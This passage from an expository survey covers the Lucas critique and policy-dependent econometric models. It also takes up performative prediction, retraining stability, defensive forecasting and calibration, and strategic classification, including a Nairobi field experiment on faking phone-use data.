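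Forecasters in the 1970s patched their models in much this way. Lucas observed that they mostly ignored data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations frequently and moved the intercepts after a run of errors in one direction. He accepted that this worked well for short-term forecasting. The Solomonoff mixture could also add patches, which would increase its total log loss by only a limited amount. But a government choosing between policies needs to know their effects before any data from the new regime exist.

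### Modelling the decisions

Lucas's remedy was to describe policy as a rule, such as "raise interest rates by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation", and to estimate how people's behaviour depends on the numbers in that rule. Economists who follow this approach usually assume rational expectations, John Muth's idea that people's forecasts agree with the probabilities in the model. To evaluate a new rule, they keep the structural parameters fixed, substitute the new rule and solve for the behaviour that is best for people who expect it. Many central banks now use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models for this purpose.

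The method requires people to know the rule. Lucas thought nobody could predict the response to a series of improvised, unexplained decisions, because an outside observer cannot tell how people will interpret such decisions. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast the responses of citizens "must take the latter into their confidence".

Many of the economists whose models Lucas attacked accepted the problem but rejected rational expectations as the solution. Goutsmedt and colleagues quote Franco Modigliani, who doubted that ordinary people know what money growth means for the economy. Lawrence Klein, who had built several of the leading models, preferred to ask people what they expected and to model their answers. He also objected that economists were using the same data to infer people's expectations and to estimate the model that was supposed to explain them.

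Machine learning is another way to make behaviour depend on policy. In *ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025), simulated households learn by trial and error how much to work and save, with the tax rates among their inputs. When the simulated government changes the rates, the households adjust without retraining. The modeller doesn't have to solve for optimal behaviour by hand, but must still specify what the households want.

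### How large is the effect?

Lucas showed that relations can shift, but not by how much in any particular case. At first, the experience of the 1970s seemed to show that the shift was large. Lucas and Thomas Sargent wrote in 1979 that the models of the late 1960s had predicted that the United States could sustain 4% unemployment with 4% inflation. Policy in the following decade was inflationary on average, yet unemployment rose to its highest level since the 1930s, a result they called "econometric failure on a grand scale".

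The economists who used those models blamed oil and food prices. According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, Klein found that an existing model produced rising inflation and unemployment together when given a food or fuel price shock. Alan Blinder reported no sign that the Phillips curve's coefficients on past values had shifted, and Otto Eckstein ranked changes in policy regime among the minor sources of forecasting error. Stanley Fischer agreed with Lucas's theoretical point but complained that economists had asserted its practical importance without demonstrating it. The two explanations are hard to separate using the decade's data, because an oil shock and a rise in expected inflation both raise inflation at a given level of unemployment.

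Changes at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, provide a more direct test. *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 1999) compares two kinds of small model on data from 1966 to 1997. Backward-looking models predict inflation and output from their own past values and interest rates, and should break down when policy changes, according to Lucas's argument. Forward-looking models include rational expectations and are supposed to survive such changes. The paper tests for breaks in 1979, when the Federal Reserve began a new campaign against inflation, and at two later changes of procedure or leadership.

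The results were nearly the opposite of those expected from the theory. The backward-looking model showed no significant break at any of these dates. If its parameters had been stable, chance would have produced differences as large as those observed at least 19% of the time. For the simplest forward-looking model, the corresponding figure was below one in ten million. A version that allowed random shocks to persist did better, but still failed the stability test at the usual 5% level. After 1979, the backward-looking model's inflation predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with actual inflation, compared with 0.64 for the better forward-looking model.

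When Estrella and Fuhrer searched for a break at any date, they found a moderately significant one in the backward-looking model in 1983, and they concluded that none of the models was stable over the whole period. Even when a test finds no break, that does not show that the model would stay stable under larger policy changes that have not yet occurred.

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, used simulated economies to study why a backward-looking model might remain stable even if people look ahead. Lucas's argument holds by construction in these economies, because the people in them know the central bank's rule and respond to it. Each simulation ran for 120 quarters under one rule and 120 under another, with the change based on estimates of how the Federal Reserve's behaviour had shifted. Rudebusch then fitted a backward-looking model and tested it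 for a break at the date the rule changed.

The test was designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing had changed. Across the forward-looking economies and pairs of rules, it typically detected the real change only about 6% of the time, and never more than 16%. This was partly because the coefficients moved little. The shifts mattered more when spending was more sensitive to interest rates. Rudebusch mentions a simulation study by Jesper Lindé that found significant shifts, but argues that its model of the economy was less realistic.

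Rudebusch's design leaves out two important cases. It holds the constant terms of the equations fixed, although a new inflation target would change them. In the Phillips curve example, only the intercept shifts. The design also requires the economy to be stable under both rules. By some estimates, the Federal Reserve of the 1960s and 1970s raised interest rates by less than one point for each extra point of inflation. That response would have made the simulated economies unstable, so Rudebusch adjusted those estimates upwards.

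*The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models* (Surico and Lubik, 2010) examines an economy with such a weak response. Inflation can then rise simply because people expect it to, much as a bank can fail because depositors expect a run. In the paper's simulations, changing to a stronger rule altered both the coefficients of a backward-looking model and the size of its random errors. This matters for the earlier tests, because a test that assumes errors of constant size can miss a change in the coefficients. These studies suggest that the effect was small for moderate changes between stabilising rules. They give much less reason to expect a small effect when policymakers adopt a new inflation target, or replace a rule that fails to control inflation with one that does.

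### Are structural parameters stable?

Estrella and Fuhrer point out that even a forward-looking model that includes preferences and technologies will break down when policy changes if it misstates people's aims, their constraints or how they form expectations. Their simplest forward-looking model broke down because its intercepts shifted. Tests showed no significant shift in its other coefficients, but the model fitted the data so poorly that the tests had little chance of detecting one.

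Some supposedly structural parameters probably also depend on policy. Many DSGE models assume that a fixed share of firms can change their prices each period, or that wage contracts have a fixed length. Critics doubt that this share or length would stay the same under a different policy. A firm that revises its prices once a year when inflation is 2% has good reason to revise them more often when inflation is 20%.

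In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman reports an argument by Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon that Lucas and Sargent's remedy is itself vulnerable to the Lucas critique. Economists using the method typically assume that people regard the present policy rule as permanent, then replace it with another that people also regard as permanent. But people with rational expectations would know that governments sometimes change their rules. Christopher Sims argued that they would assign probabilities to the possible rules in advance, in which case an apparent change of regime is one of the outcomes they had already allowed for.

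### Modest changes and measured surprises

These doubts have led some economists to ask when they can do without a full structural model. One answer is when a policy change is modest, because people don't revise their view of policy after every unusual decision. Leeper and Zha (2003) developed a way to project the effects of such changes in monetary policy that respects Lucas's argument. Suppose that each quarter a central bank's interest rate is normally 0.25 percentage points above or below the rate set by its rule, with equal probability. A single quarter above the rule gives people no reason to think that the rule has changed. Eight quarters in a row above it would happen by chance only once in 256 times, and by then many people would suspect a new policy.

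Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, ran into this limit when they calculated the best path for US interest rates over the eight quarters from the start of 2006. To follow that path using only unexpected changes, the Federal Reserve would have needed large surprises for several quarters in a row. They acknowledge that it is less plausible that people would keep being surprised in that case.

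Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf, and separately Régis Barnichon and Geert Mesters, proposed another approach in 2023. It assumes that a policy rule affects people's behavior only through the interest rates it leads them to expect. An economist can then measure how the economy responded to several kinds of past surprise, such as an immediate rise in rates and news of a rise next year, and combine these responses to reproduce the path that a new rule would create. In a large class of linear models, the result is valid despite the Lucas critique, without the economist having to specify preferences or technologies.

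Finding enough different surprises in the data is difficult. Kitagawa and Martinalli had three, which let them control the expected path of interest rates only at certain dates. When they treated the estimated responses as exact, the recommended path differed in shape and sign from the one they had found for unexpected changes. When they averaged over the uncertainty, the recommendation was steadier, with rates rising at first and then partly reversing.

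### Learned world models under a new policy

A world model is a learned simulator that predicts how an environment will change, so that an AI system can try out plans before acting. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) tests whether such models still predict well after economic policy changes. Its benchmark uses eight simulated economies with 11 to 230 variables, including a model from the European Central Bank. Because a DSGE model generates all the data, the correct answer is known under every policy.

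Xu trained five kinds of learner, from a linear regression to a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models), on data from one policy. They had to predict every variable one period ahead, given the current state and the next period's random shocks. Xu then changed the policy rule and tested them again. For comparison, Xu trained the same learners on an equal amount of data that the DSGE model generated under various policies and with unusually large shocks. The table shows two learners' errors under the new policy, in units based on how much each variable varied in the original data. Under the original policy, errors were between about 0.004 and 0.08.

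| Change of policy | Linear, one policy | Transformer, one policy | Linear, varied data | Transformer, varied data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government spending | 0.69 | 2.91 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| More generous unemployment benefit | 5.68 | 4.23 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Carbon tax | 6.69 | 6.91 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Lower cost of starting a firm | 18.88 | 15.11 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Central bank reacts more strongly to inflation | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

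The large failures occurred where the new policy moved the economy into conditions absent from the training data. Cheaper entry, for example, raised the number of firms in the simulation from about 8.7 to 12.4. A stronger response to inflation kept the economy closer to its usual state, and errors stayed small even though people's decision rules had changed. This agrees with Rudebusch's finding that moderate changes in the central bank's rule have little effect on backward-looking relations. It also suggests that much of the error in the other cases came from extrapolating to unfamiliar conditions. The benchmark does not separate that source of error from the change in decision rules that Lucas described.

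The linear model's simplicity did little to help it predict the economy under a new policy. When Xu kept the policy fixed and made the random shocks five times as large, the linear model did much better than the transformer, with an error of 0.25 against 3.82 in the economy with government spending. But after the change in unemployment benefit or entry costs, its errors were even larger than the transformer's. The linear model had learned a compact summary of the economy under one policy, from data that didn't show how the economy would behave under another.

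Training on varied data fixed most of the large failures, but those data covered the range of policies that Xu then tested, so the learners did not have to work out the effects of an unfamiliar kind of policy. Xu also did not compare the DSGE data with equally varied data from a source without economic structure, so the benefit may come from the variety alone. Because the DSGE model was correct by construction, the benchmark can't show how well its data would prepare a learner for a real economy that the model describes incorrectly.

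## The performative prediction view: retraining, stable forecasts and calibration

When people's reactions make a predictive model less accurate, the company that runs it usually retrains it on recent data, and retrains it again if people react to the new version. It seldom models people's decisions, which is what Lucas recommended. In the original paper on *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied when this cycle converges and how good the final model is. Later researchers have studied how much a forecaster can guarantee without knowing anything about how people react.

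### The data a model causes

The framework describes a reacting environment by a "distribution map", a response law whose input is a whole model. For each model θ, it gives the distribution of data that people produce once that model is in use. Let L(θ, θ′) be the average loss of model θ′ on the data that model θ causes. Then

θ is performatively stable if L(θ, θ) ≤ L(θ, θ′) for every other model θ′

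θ is performatively optimal if L(θ, θ) ≤ L(θ′, θ′) for every other model θ′

A stable model is the best fit to the data it causes, so retraining returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data it causes. Engineers can check stability using only the data they have, but Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that to check optimality, they would have to know what data every alternative model would have caused.

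Perdomo and colleagues distinguish the two ideas using a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same arithmetic applies to a streaming service that tells viewers how likely they are to finish a film. Suppose that without forecasts, viewers finish 70% of comedies and 30% of documentaries, and that the completion rate rises 2 percentage points for every 10 points a forecast is above 50%, and falls 2 for every 10 below. The stable forecasts are then 75% for comedies and 25% for documentaries, and each matches the completion rate it produces. Their average squared error, counting a finished film as 1 and an unfinished one as 0, is 0.1875.

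The optimal forecasts are about 83% and 17%. Viewers then finish only 77% of the comedies, so the forecasts are too extreme, but the squared error falls to 0.1833. The extreme forecasts make viewers slightly more predictable, which reduces the error by more than being wrong about the rate adds to it.

### When retraining settles down

In the road example, congestion is y = 0.9 − b·p, where p is the app's forecast. If the app retrains only on the latest traffic, each forecast equals the congestion that followed the previous forecast.

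| Round | Forecast when b = 0.5 | Forecast when b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.650 | 0.563 |
| 5 | 0.575 | 0.056 |
| 6 | 0.613 | 0.816 |

The fixed point is 0.6 on the first road, where b = 0.5, and 0.36 on the second, where b = 1.5. Each round of retraining multiplies the gap between the forecast and the fixed point by −b, so the forecasts approach 0.6 on the first road and move away from 0.36 on the second. Congestion can't fall below zero, so the second app ends up alternating forever between two forecasts. A forecast of 0.9 empties the road, and the next forecast, of zero, brings congestion back to 0.9. The existence proofs of 1954 guarantee that each road has a correct forecast, but retraining reaches it only on the first.

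Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε·β/γ < 1

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, the most their distribution can move per unit of change in the model. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the loss's minimum upward curvature. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most ε·β/γ, so if this factor is below 1, all starting models converge to the same one. For squared error in the road example, β equals γ and ε equals b, so the condition is b < 1.

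The paper also gives examples where retraining never settles because just one of the assumptions fails. When they all hold, the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Kε/γ, where K is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. This bound shrinks to zero as people react less, so retraining does fairly well when the reaction is weak.

### Solving for the forecast directly

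The app on the second road fails because it doesn't take its own forecasts into account. If it did, it could work out an accurate forecast from its first three. A forecast of 0.30 produced congestion of 0.45, and a forecast of 0.45 produced 0.225. Raising the forecast by 0.15 therefore lowered congestion by 0.225, which gives b = 0.225/0.15 = 1.5. The intercept is 0.45 + 1.5 × 0.30 = 0.9. Solving p = 0.9 − 1.5p gives p = 0.36, so the app would be right if it published 0.36 next.

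Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, calls this "two-step decoding" and proves that it works for models with many inputs, even if people react more strongly to some predictions than to others. A learner with a simplicity prior would find the same line if its data included the forecasts. Both approaches depend on the law staying the same between rounds. Hardt shows that if the demand for the road or the strength of the reaction changes, the learner can no longer recover b from successive forecasts. Two-step decoding also assumes enough data in each round to average out the noise.

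Engineers can also stop the cycle without learning the law, for example by adding a penalty for large forecasts, a technique statisticians normally use against overfitting. With a penalty that halves every forecast, the app on the second road settles at about 0.26. This forecast is wrong, since congestion is then 0.51, but anyone who knows b can convert it to 0.36.

Another way is to train on all past traffic instead of only the latest. If the app always forecasts the average congestion so far, its forecasts run 0.30, 0.45, 0.338, 0.356, 0.359 and approach 0.36. The forecasts end up correct even though the app's model still wrongly assumes that drivers don't react to them.

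Hardt also considers self-fulfilling forecasts, such as a platform's scores for its videos. Suppose the platform displays high-scoring videos more prominently, so that clicks depend 90% on the score and 10% on quality. Each round of retraining then removes a tenth of the remaining gap between scores and quality, and the scores eventually match quality. If the feedback is so strong that scores would grow without limit, the platform can rescale them to a fixed overall size after each round. The ranking of the videos still approaches their ranking by quality, but the scores no longer predict clicks.

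The same arithmetic applies to language models trained partly on their own output. If each new training set includes even a small fixed share of human text, successive models approach the distribution of human text. The proof assumes that every model fits its training data perfectly, so it leaves out errors from finite samples.

### Reactions that are strong or sudden

The convergence theorem requires a weak and smooth reaction. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call these restrictions "patently false in practice", because institutions often act when a prediction crosses a threshold. Schools in Wisconsin, for example, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off, and the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cut-off.

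With such jumps, a stable model may not exist. If the reaction is smooth but strong, a stable model exists, though finding it can be PPAD-hard, that is, at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in general. No efficient method is known for that problem.

Randomising avoids both obstacles. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), Farina and Perdomo start from any "no-regret" learning algorithm, one whose average excess loss over the best single model shrinks to zero whatever data arrive. The algorithm deploys a series of models, and afterwards one of these is picked at random for each new prediction. The resulting mixture is approximately stable, because no single model would have done noticeably better on the data the mixture causes. The proof needs no assumption about how people react, because a no-regret guarantee covers every sequence of data, including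 data produced by people reacting to the algorithm's own models.

On the earlier road that jams exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, an app that retrains on only the latest day alternates forever between forecasting 0 and 1, and is completely wrong every day. If it instead retrains on all past days, which is a no-regret method for squared error, its forecasts approach 0.5 and its squared error approaches 0.25, the lowest any constant forecast can achieve on this road.

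The result extends to several learners whose models jointly affect the data, such as competing navigation apps. Their joint record is stable in the sense that none of them would have gained by using one fixed model throughout. This condition is weaker than the Nash equilibrium in the theorems about rational players.

Finding a stable mixture can take many deployments. Farina and Perdomo's newer algorithm needs roughly d·log(1/ε), where d is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and ε is now the permitted error. For 100 parameters and an error of 0.001, that is roughly 1,000 deployments. They estimate that a large platform may manage only a few dozen a year, so this could take decades. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better against the hardest reactions, though real reactions may be easier.

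The guarantee also requires the loss to be convex, meaning bowl-shaped, as a function of the model's parameters. Farina and Perdomo give a non-convex example in which no mixture comes close to being stable. Neural networks generally have non-convex losses, so the guarantee does not directly apply to them.

### Calibration without trusting a prior

Defensive forecasting drops the search for a best model and aims only for forecasts that agree with outcomes. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, present it as a game against a sceptic who bets at the forecaster's odds. Before each round, the sceptic announces a stake S(p) for every forecast p that the forecaster might make, with a negative stake meaning a bet against the event. The forecaster then chooses p. The event happens (y = 1) or doesn't (y = 0), and the sceptic gains

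S(p)·(y − p)

A sceptic who grows rich has shown that the forecasts were bad. But the forecaster can always keep the sceptic from growing rich if the stake S(p) changes continuously with the forecast p. If S(p) is zero for some p, the forecaster announces that p and the sceptic has nothing at stake. If S(p) is positive everywhere, the forecaster announces 1, and if it is negative everywhere, 0. In each case the sceptic gains nothing, whatever the outcome, and the forecaster needs no opinion about what will happen.

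To obtain calibrated forecasts, the forecaster imagines a sceptic who bets on the forecaster's past mistakes:

S(p) = sum over past rounds of k(p, pᵢ)·(yᵢ − pᵢ)

The weight k(p, pᵢ) is close to 1 if the past forecast pᵢ was near p, and close to 0 if it was far from p. Suppose an app forecast a jam with probability 0.3 on ten days and 0.7 on ten others, and the road jammed on five days in each group. Forecasts near 0.3 have been too low, so S(0.3) is about 5 − 3 = 2. Forecasts near 0.7 have been too high, so S(0.7) is about 5 − 7 = −2. The stake crosses zero at 0.5, so the app's next forecast is 0.5.

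*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives a short proof of how fast the average error shrinks. The forecaster chooses each forecast so that its error cannot reinforce the accumulated error. The square of the accumulated error therefore grows by at most a fixed amount M² per round. After T rounds, the accumulated error is at most M√T and the average error at most M/√T. These bounds hold even if someone chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast.

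The calibration of defensive forecasts is consistent with Putnam's argument that every computable learner fails on some simple sequence. On a road that jams exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, defensive forecasts approach 0.5 and lose about one bit a day, as his argument implies. They still count as calibrated because a continuous test can't separate a forecast of 0.499 from one of 0.501. A test with a sharp cut-off at 0.5 would reveal the miscalibration at once, since the road jams after every forecast below 0.5 and never after one above it.

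Vovk and colleagues note that a little randomisation is enough to pass sharp tests too. But this works only if the outcome can't depend on the number the forecaster draws. Drivers who see the displayed number before setting out would still cause a jam after every forecast below 0.5.

Calibration can also be a very low standard. Perdomo and Recht consider a test that compares only the average forecast with the average outcome. Under this test, the defensive method repeats yesterday's outcome as today's forecast. On a road that alternates daily between jammed and clear, every forecast could be wrong while the two averages agree almost perfectly. Stronger tests compare the averages separately for forecasts of different sizes, but a forecaster who ignores the weather can pass those too. Vovk and colleagues therefore let the tests depend on other information, such as rainfall.

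### From a sequence of forecasts to a fixed rule

Defensive forecasting keeps adjusting as outcomes arrive, but a hospital may want one rule for every new patient. Perdomo showed in 2025 how to convert a defensive method into such a rule. The hospital runs the method on n patients, publishing each forecast and recording the outcome, and saves the n forecasting rules that the method used. For each later patient, it picks one of the saved rules at random and applies it.

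This method converts online learning, where data arrive one case at a time, into batch learning, which produces a finished rule. It works because the online guarantee already covers outcomes that depend on the forecast. If a saved rule is picked at random, the expected error for a new patient is the average of the saved rules' expected errors. That average differs from the average error on the n recorded patients only by chance, and the difference shrinks as n grows.

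In the theorem, a test is a function c(x, p) with values between −1 and 1, where x stands for what the hospital knows about the patient. The rule passes if c(x, p)·(y − p) averages close to zero. For a finite collection of N tests that are continuous in p, the average error on every test is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

√(N/n) + 4·√((log N + log(1/δ)) / n)

With 1,000 tests, a million patients and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.044. Four times as many patients would halve it. The limit shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), which is the best possible rate in general, because even estimating the bias of a coin takes as much data.

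The theorem allows the reaction to have any form, including jumps. The forecast may change a patient's outcome but not the facts that go into the forecast, so the theorem doesn't cover loan applicants who alter their records. The response law must also be the same for later patients as for the first n.

### Forecasts that pass every test and explain nothing

Perdomo's counterexample has no inputs apart from the forecast itself. It could describe a weekly street market that people visit if they expect others to be there. Let p be the published probability of a busy market. The actual probability is

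p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5

p − 0.01 if p is above 0.5

No single forecast is correct, because each misses by 0.01, but randomising solves this. If the forecaster announces 0.5 in half the weeks, chosen at random, and 0.502 in the other half, the probability of a busy market is 0.51 in the first case and 0.492 in the second. The average forecast and the average outcome are both 0.501.

The forecaster passes more demanding tests as well. If the second forecast is 0.5 + α, the average error on a test c is

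0.005·[c(0.5) − c(0.5 + α)]

For any continuous test, the two values of c come together as α shrinks, so the error approaches zero. By these standards the forecasts are as well calibrated as anyone could ask, but they are useless for telling busy weeks from quiet ones. Compare them with what would happen if the forecaster published the same number every week:

| Forecast every week | Probability of a busy market | Average squared error |
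|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The calibrated forecaster's squared error is about 0.25, equal to the variance of the outcomes. This is essentially the worst error any forecast could have produced here, and 25 times the error from always announcing 0 or always announcing 1.

The market is unpredictable only because the forecaster keeps announcing that it is, but the record would not reveal this. The record looks like a series of fair coin tosses, and a learner with a simplicity prior would describe it that way. Retraining would not reveal the cause either. Perdomo proves that calibrated forecasts are performatively stable for squared error, provided the calibration tests include the rival rules. On the data from these weeks, no rival rule beats a forecast of one half.

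Perdomo built the example to prove that this can happen, and it is little evidence of how often it does. The example works only if outcomes react so strongly to the forecast that almost any forecast nearly comes true. In the streaming example, where a 10-point change in the forecast moves viewers by only 2 points, the stable forecast's error was within 3% of the optimal forecast's error.

### Choosing which forecast to make true

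For the street market, always announcing 0 is as accurate as always announcing 1, but the first leaves the traders without customers and the second brings a crowd almost every week. Both are more accurate than leaving the result open. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy would therefore have a reason to make people predictable, whether or not that is good for them.

Perdomo argues that good prediction in such cases requires steering outcomes, and that the loss function should express what people want from the forecast. For instance, a loss of −y rewards busy markets. But a forecaster minimizing that loss has no reason to be truthful. To maximize the number of films finished, the streaming service would announce a 100% chance of finishing every comedy. Viewers would finish 80%, and might then learn to discount the forecasts. The framework leaves out this learning because it assumes that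 the same model always causes the same data.

Skill at forecasting also doesn't qualify anyone to choose the aim. A hospital or school already has a duty to its patients or students and decides who gets help, so it can reasonably choose the forecasting rule that leads to the best results for them. An election forecaster who could make either candidate win by choosing which number to publish has no comparable authority to choose the outcome. In cases like the street market, the people affected have the best claim to decide, and the forecaster can help by telling them that more than one forecast would come true if published.

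To keep the jobs separate, the forecaster can estimate the response law, and whoever is accountable can choose among the outcomes it allows. Perdomo describes a similar approach, from earlier work with Michael Kim, for cases with only a few possible decisions. It learns how outcomes depend on each decision and then finds the best rule for a given aim. Farina and Perdomo report that there are still few methods for finding optimal models, and that all of them rely on strong simplifying assumptions about how people react.

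Estimating a response law also means trying different forecasts on real people, which can be expensive or unethical. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how a real population responded to a range of deployed models. Researchers instead test their methods on invented response laws, or on real records with an invented reaction added.

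## Are simple rules easier to game?

Many people suspect that a preference for short rules produces rules that are easy to exploit. If a lender announces that it approves anyone who makes twenty phone calls a week, applicants know exactly what to do. They would learn much less from a published neural network with a thousand inputs. A field experiment in Kenya helps test this suspicion, because it recorded how people responded to different models when they had a reason to change a prediction about themselves.

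Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. A designer announces a rule that accepts or rejects people based on features such as test marks or phone use. People then decide whether to change their features to get accepted, which takes effort or money. The designer wants to accept those who were qualified before any changes. In the basic version, the changes don't make anyone more qualified.

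### Moving the line

Suppose a lender accepts credit scores of 600 or more, and a loan is worth enough that any applicant would pay to raise their score by up to 30 points. Everyone with a true score of at least 570 then gets a loan. If the lender raises the cutoff to 630, the people who get loans are exactly those with true scores of at least 600.

Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, describe the general version. A linear rule multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and accepts anyone whose total reaches a threshold. If the effort of changing features is measured by the straight-line distance moved, everyone who games the rule moves in the same direction, and those newly accepted come from a strip of constant width next to the boundary. Raising the threshold to match the strip's width cancels the effect, so a linear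 rule can be as accurate with gaming as without it.

This correction hurts honest applicants with true scores from 600 to 629, who now have to pay to game the rule to get loans they already qualified for. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) calls this expense to qualified people "social burden".

The correction also works only if everyone is equally good at gaming. Suppose half the applicants can't raise their scores at all. If the line is at 600, the lender accepts unqualified applicants with true scores from 570 to 599 who can game the rule. If the line is at 630, it rejects qualified applicants with scores from 600 to 629 who can't. No single line is right for both groups, so the harm depends on how much applicants differ in their ability to game.

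### Paying people to fake their phone use

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured this ability in Nairobi. Their experiment imitated "digital credit" apps, which decide whether to lend based on how people use their phones. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind. Keeping the rules secret had not fully protected the lenders. One fraudster spent months working out a lender's algorithm with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day.

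The researchers recruited 1,557 people, who installed an app that recorded over 1,000 measures of phone use. In some weeks, participants received a payment whatever they did, which revealed their natural behaviour. In other weeks, the app offered a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. These rewards showed how hard each behaviour was to fake. In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. Some saw the formula and a calculator for their payment, while others were told only what the app was meant to predict.

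The researchers assumed that the cost of faking grows with the square of the change. If a rule pays b cents for each unit of a behaviour, a person gains most by changing it by

b / c

units, where c measures how costly the behaviour is to fake. They used the estimates of c to build a "strategy-robust" rule, which is the rule that predicts best after people have responded to it. For comparison, they built a standard rule with LASSO, a common method that assumes behaviour will stay the same. The table shows the two rules for guessing income.

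| Behaviour in a week | Cost of faking, c | Standard rule pays (cents) | Robust rule pays (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each text sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Each text received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Each evening text | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Each call made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

By this formula, a typical person would send about 11 fewer texts a week under the standard rule (0.395/0.035) and about three fewer under the robust rule. If everyone cut their texts by the same number, the designer could adjust the rule's constant term, much as the lender moved its line. But people at the 90th percentile for ease of gaming found it about twice as easy as people at the 10th.

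When the researchers disclosed the standard rules, the average error of the payments rose from $3.78 to $4.64, or 23%. When they disclosed the robust rules, the error was $4.13, 9.3% above that of the secret standard rules. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, reported about 8% instead of 9.3%. The advantage of the robust rules under disclosure was statistically significant for all the characteristics the app predicted taken together, but for income alone it could easily have been chance. The rules also had little accuracy to lose, since phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence.

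When participants didn't see the formula, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they did. A published rule too complicated to understand might protect a lender from gaming in a similar way. The experiment couldn't test this, because every rule was a weighted sum of at most three behaviours.

### Simple inputs and simple rules

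In the experiment, Björkegren and colleagues report, complex behaviours, such as how much the length of a person's calls varies, were harder to fake than simple ones, such as the average length. The 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* lists costs for 64 behaviours, including 0.03 for each text sent and 28 for making the number of texts vary a lot from one weekday to the next. A person can send twenty extra texts in a few minutes, but changing the weekday pattern takes a week of planning.

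These figures are only suggestive because the units differ. Adding one second to the average length of all calls is a bigger change than adding one text, and its estimated cost is over 3 million even though an average is a simple measure. The method also gives higher cost estimates when there is little response in the data, so the highest figures may only mean that the researchers couldn't detect any faking.

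A rule can be short and still use inputs that are hard to fake, but a learner that prefers simple rules may choose the wrong inputs. LASSO penalises large weights, which usually leaves only a few inputs in the rule. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, one input predicted the outcome better than another but was eight times as easy to fake. As they increased the penalty, LASSO dropped the input that was hard to fake and kept the easy one. A simplicity prior would have the same problem if its data came from before anyone had a reason to game the rule, because those data don't show how hard each input is to fake.

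Banning every input that people can fake makes a rule simpler but can also remove useful information. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, the robust method did better than a ban. It kept some easily faked behaviours but gave them less weight.

### What a curved rule cannot do

A linear rule has a straight boundary between the people it accepts and those it rejects. More flexible models, such as neural networks, can have curved boundaries, and gaming changes the shape of these boundaries as well as their position. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld assume that each person will move up to a distance α to reach the nearest accepted point. They compare the rule the designer announces with the effective rule, which describes who ends up accepted based on where they started.

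For example, suppose a rule accepts everyone inside a circle of radius r. People up to α outside the circle will move into it, so the effective rule accepts a circle of radius r + α. The curvature of a circle, κ, is 1 divided by its radius. Gaming therefore changes the curvature from 1/r to 1/(r + α), which is the same as

κ / (1 + ακ)

If the rule instead rejects everyone inside a circle, the curvature counts as negative and the rejected circle shrinks to a radius of r − α. The same formula holds at ordinary points on any smooth boundary, where r is the radius of the circle that best fits the curve there. The table shows examples with α = 1.

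| Announced rule | Announced curvature | Effective curvature | Effective rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a circle of radius 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | Accepts a circle of radius 1.5 |
| Accept a circle of radius 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Accepts a circle of radius 3 |
| Accept one side of a straight line | 0 | 0 | Same line, moved by 1 |
| Reject a circle of radius 2 | −0.5 | −1 | Rejects a circle of radius 1 |
| Reject a circle of radius 0.5 | −2 | None | Accepts everyone |

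The designer can't achieve every effective rule. Everyone within a distance α of the accepted circle can get in, however small that circle is, so the effective circle has a radius of at least α, and the designer can't accept exactly the people inside a smaller one. More generally, no effective boundary can have a curvature above 1/α.

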